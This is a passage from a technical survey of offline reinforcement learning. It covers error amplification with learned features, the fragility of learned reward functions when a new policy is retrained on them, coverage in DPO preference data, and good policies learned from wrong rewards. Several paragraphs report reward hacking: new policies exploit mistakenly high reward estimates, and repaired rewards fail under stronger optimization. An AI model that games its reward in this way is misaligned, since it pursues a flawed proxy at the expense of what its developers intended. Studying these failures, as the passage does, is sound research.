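The lower bound of Wang, Foster and Kakade left open whether errors grow exponentially when the features are those that neural networks learn in practice. Wang, Salakhutdinov and colleagues (2021) tested this on six standard control tasks in *Instabilities of Offline RL with Pre-Trained Neural Representation*. They trained a policy online and used the last hidden layer of its value network as features. They then evaluated this policy offline, using a million of its own transitions plus data from other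 policies.

The table shows the typical error of least-squares temporal difference learning on two tasks that simulate walking robots. The true values average about 321 for Hopper and 337 for Walker2d.

| Task | Target policy's data only | 0.5 million random transitions added | 1 million added | 2 million added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2.2 | 9.4 | 13.2 | 16.9 |
| Walker2d | 13.9 | 32.7 | 45.6 | 67.8 |

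Even in the last column, a third of the data came from the target policy, so the coverage coefficient was about 3. That is small by the standards of the tabular bounds, but the low-distribution-shift condition for discounted problems is much stricter.

Fitted Q-iteration was often much less accurate when Wang and colleagues added a million transitions from a weaker policy, and its error sometimes grew exponentially with the number of rounds. In 19 of 24 such tests, the error was larger than the true difference in value between the target policy and the weaker one, so the estimate could not reliably compare the two policies. The researchers used the regularization setting with the lowest true error, which a purely offline learner could not identify.

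The features may represent the value function poorly in states that the target policy rarely visits, so adding records from those states could distort the fit even without error amplification. A simulation removed this confound by making the values exactly linear in 100 features and the rewards noiseless. With 100 or 200 records, the error of fitted Q-iteration still grew exponentially.

In both experiments, the data contain enough information to avoid the failure. In the simulation, each record gives one exact linear equation for the parameters, so solving 100 independent equations would recover all of them. In the control tasks, a learner that knew which records came from the target policy could discard the rest and match the results in the first column of the table. By contrast, in the hidden-subset problem of Foster and colleagues, the learner cannot tell which records to discard.

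The earlier experiments tested policy evaluation with fixed features. The 2025 lock experiment tested choosing a policy with networks that learn their own features, and again showed that errors accumulate over the horizon.

### Training a new policy on a learned reward

A learned reward may work for the policy that helped produce its training data and fail for a different one. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues tested this in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) with HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. They first trained a policy and a reward model together, using synthetic comparisons of the policy's behaviour as labels. They then froze the reward model and used it to train a new policy from scratch.

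McKinney and colleagues varied the first policy's total training from 1 million to 8 million steps but kept the number of comparisons at 2,000. For each setting, they learned ten rewards and trained five new policies on each. Longer training raised the first policy's true return but lowered that of the new policies. With the longest training, nearly all the comparisons showed high-reward behaviour, so the reward model had few examples of the poor behaviour with which a new policy begins. They suggest that this shortage lowered the new policies' returns, but they did not vary the mix of examples independently of training length. Longer training had no such effect in a small grid world.

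A second grid world shows the role of missing data more clearly. It has an inner room with high rewards and an outer area that the first policy rarely visited. Single reward models sometimes assigned the outer area very high rewards, and some new policies went there and earned almost nothing. With the average of five models, every new policy did at least as well as the first one. Averaging lowered the mistakenly high reward estimates, which helped because the outer area was worse.

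*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) repeats the retraining test with hand-written rewards that the learner corrects using feedback. New policies were nearly optimal in simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic. But in the glucose task, performance fell when the new policy trained for many more steps than the method used while correcting the reward, so a reward that passes one retraining test can still fail under stronger optimization.

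For language models, the evidence on offline preference data isolates the effect of coverage less clearly. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) compares five public DPO datasets on two language models, using the same training procedure. But one dataset is about code and two focus on helpfulness, so the results could differ because of the subject or the quality of the answers. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) argues from theory that the DPO loss gives no direct signal to favour good answers missing from the comparisons. Kim and colleagues found that DPO with fresh answers from the current model outperformed offline DPO, but fresh answers can differ in quality as well as coverage. The Best-of-$N$ experiments come closer to the theory because they keep the reward model fixed while varying how strongly the developer selects for its score.

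### Good policies from wrong rewards

In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) found many cases where a bad reward does not lead to a bad policy, contrary to what the results so far suggest. They replaced the rewards in standard datasets with zeros, random numbers or the negatives of the true rewards, and trained about 16,000 agents with five offline algorithms. On several datasets, the resulting policies did better than the policy that had collected the data, and in a few cases they did better than policies trained on the true rewards.

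In the Hopper task, for example, a robot should move forward as fast as possible, and an episode ends when it falls. The data contain nothing about what happens after a fall, so a pessimistic learner assigns falling the lowest possible value. Even with zero rewards, the learner then learns to stay upright, where it has data. In one Hopper dataset, the true return is almost proportional to the length of the episode, so it depends mostly on how long the robot stays upright.

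Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately maximizes the reward in its data while staying within the states and actions that the data cover. They call data positively biased if, for any of the wrong rewards under consideration, every policy that solves this constrained problem also does well under the true reward. Their guarantee requires both this bias and data that cover the best policy.

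Suppose the clinic's doctors always chose correctly at the second visit but sometimes treated and sometimes waited at the first. Any policy that stays within the data then has a return of at least 0.60, compared with 0.80 for the best policy. A pessimistic learner trained on zero or even negated rewards therefore has a regret of at most 0.20. If the doctors had also tried both actions with every kind of patient at the second visit, the negated rewards would lead the learner to the worst policy, with a regret of 0.80.

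The experiments followed this pattern. Hopper and Walker2d data from many different policies offer an agent several ways to stay within the data, and agents trained on them with wrong rewards generally did worse than agents trained with true ones. On HalfCheetah, every episode has the same length, so surviving longer can't be a sign of higher return. Agents with wrong rewards mostly did no better there than imitation. Broad data helped in the noisy-expert experiments because the rewards were correct, but they can hurt a learner whose rewards are wrong.

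Two algorithms with provable pessimism usually kept the robots upright for longer, whereas Conservative Q-Learning failed almost completely on the Walker2d datasets when the rewards were wrong. Li and colleagues removed the final transition of episodes that ended in a fall, which matters for the Hopper and Walker2d results. If the data had shown that episodes end after a fall, a learner with negated rewards could have preferred falling to collecting more negative rewards.

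These successes are compatible with the lower bounds, which apply to families that include conflicting worlds. The two-world argument uses two worlds with the same transitions, one with the true reward and the other with its negative. When zeros replace the rewards, both worlds produce the same data, but a policy that is nearly perfect in the first is nearly as bad as possible in the second. Positive bias excludes the second world, so this conflict does not arise.

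The finding also affects which benchmarks are suitable for evaluating reward learning. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) likewise found that the actual reward had little effect in many offline benchmarks, but that it matters when the data are highly varied or come from several tasks. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) used the three wrong rewards to screen datasets. If an offline algorithm does well with them on a dataset, that dataset is unsuitable for judging a reward-learning method.

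Even with the correct rewards, the choice of benchmark can determine which method looks best. Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, trained 162,864 policies with ten algorithms on 114 datasets. An imitation method ranked first overall in continuous control, and imitation of only the better trajectories ranked first on Atari games. In random sets of ten continuous-control datasets, an algorithm other than the overall winner came first about 25% of the time, compared with about 15% in sets of 20.

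Omi and colleagues did not vary coverage independently of the datasets' other properties, so the rankings do not measure the effect of coverage. Their scores also differ from regret, since a score of 1 means that a policy matches the average return in its dataset, which can be far below the best return possible in the environment.
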